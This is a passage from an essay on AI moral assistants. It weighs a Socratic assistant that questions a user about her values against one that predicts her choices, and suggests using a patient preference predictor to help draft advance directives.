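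They prefer a Socratic assistant of the kind Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed. It talks with the user and tests her beliefs against facts, logic and ethical considerations, without giving her a verdict. If Flora says she won't eat animals that can suffer, it might ask what she knows about fish. If she says family comes first, it might ask whether that includes eating her grandmother's chicken.

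Such an assistant doesn't need a full model of its user. A program that orders Flora's lunch has to predict her answer about fish, while one that asks about fish only has to raise a question she finds worth considering. She supplies her own values as the conversation goes on, and she can easily dismiss a question based on a misunderstanding. Landes and colleagues even argue that people can learn from a remark by someone who doesn't mean it or doesn't know what he is talking about, as when a colleague's routine joke about bad statistics prompts a biologist to find a mistake in her paper.

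The assistant still influences Flora because it chooses which questions to ask. A long series of questions about animal suffering could push her in one direction as effectively as advice. A Socratic dialogue also takes time and effort, so few people want one every time they buy eggs, and it is useless to a patient who can't speak.

But she could have had that conversation earlier. Some commentators on the P4 suggest using it to draft an advance directive while the person is still well, so she can correct its predictions. A Socratic assistant could then question her about the parts she hesitates over, perhaps with her daughter in the room. The hospital would have her own answers for the situations the directive covers and would need the model's guess only for the rest.
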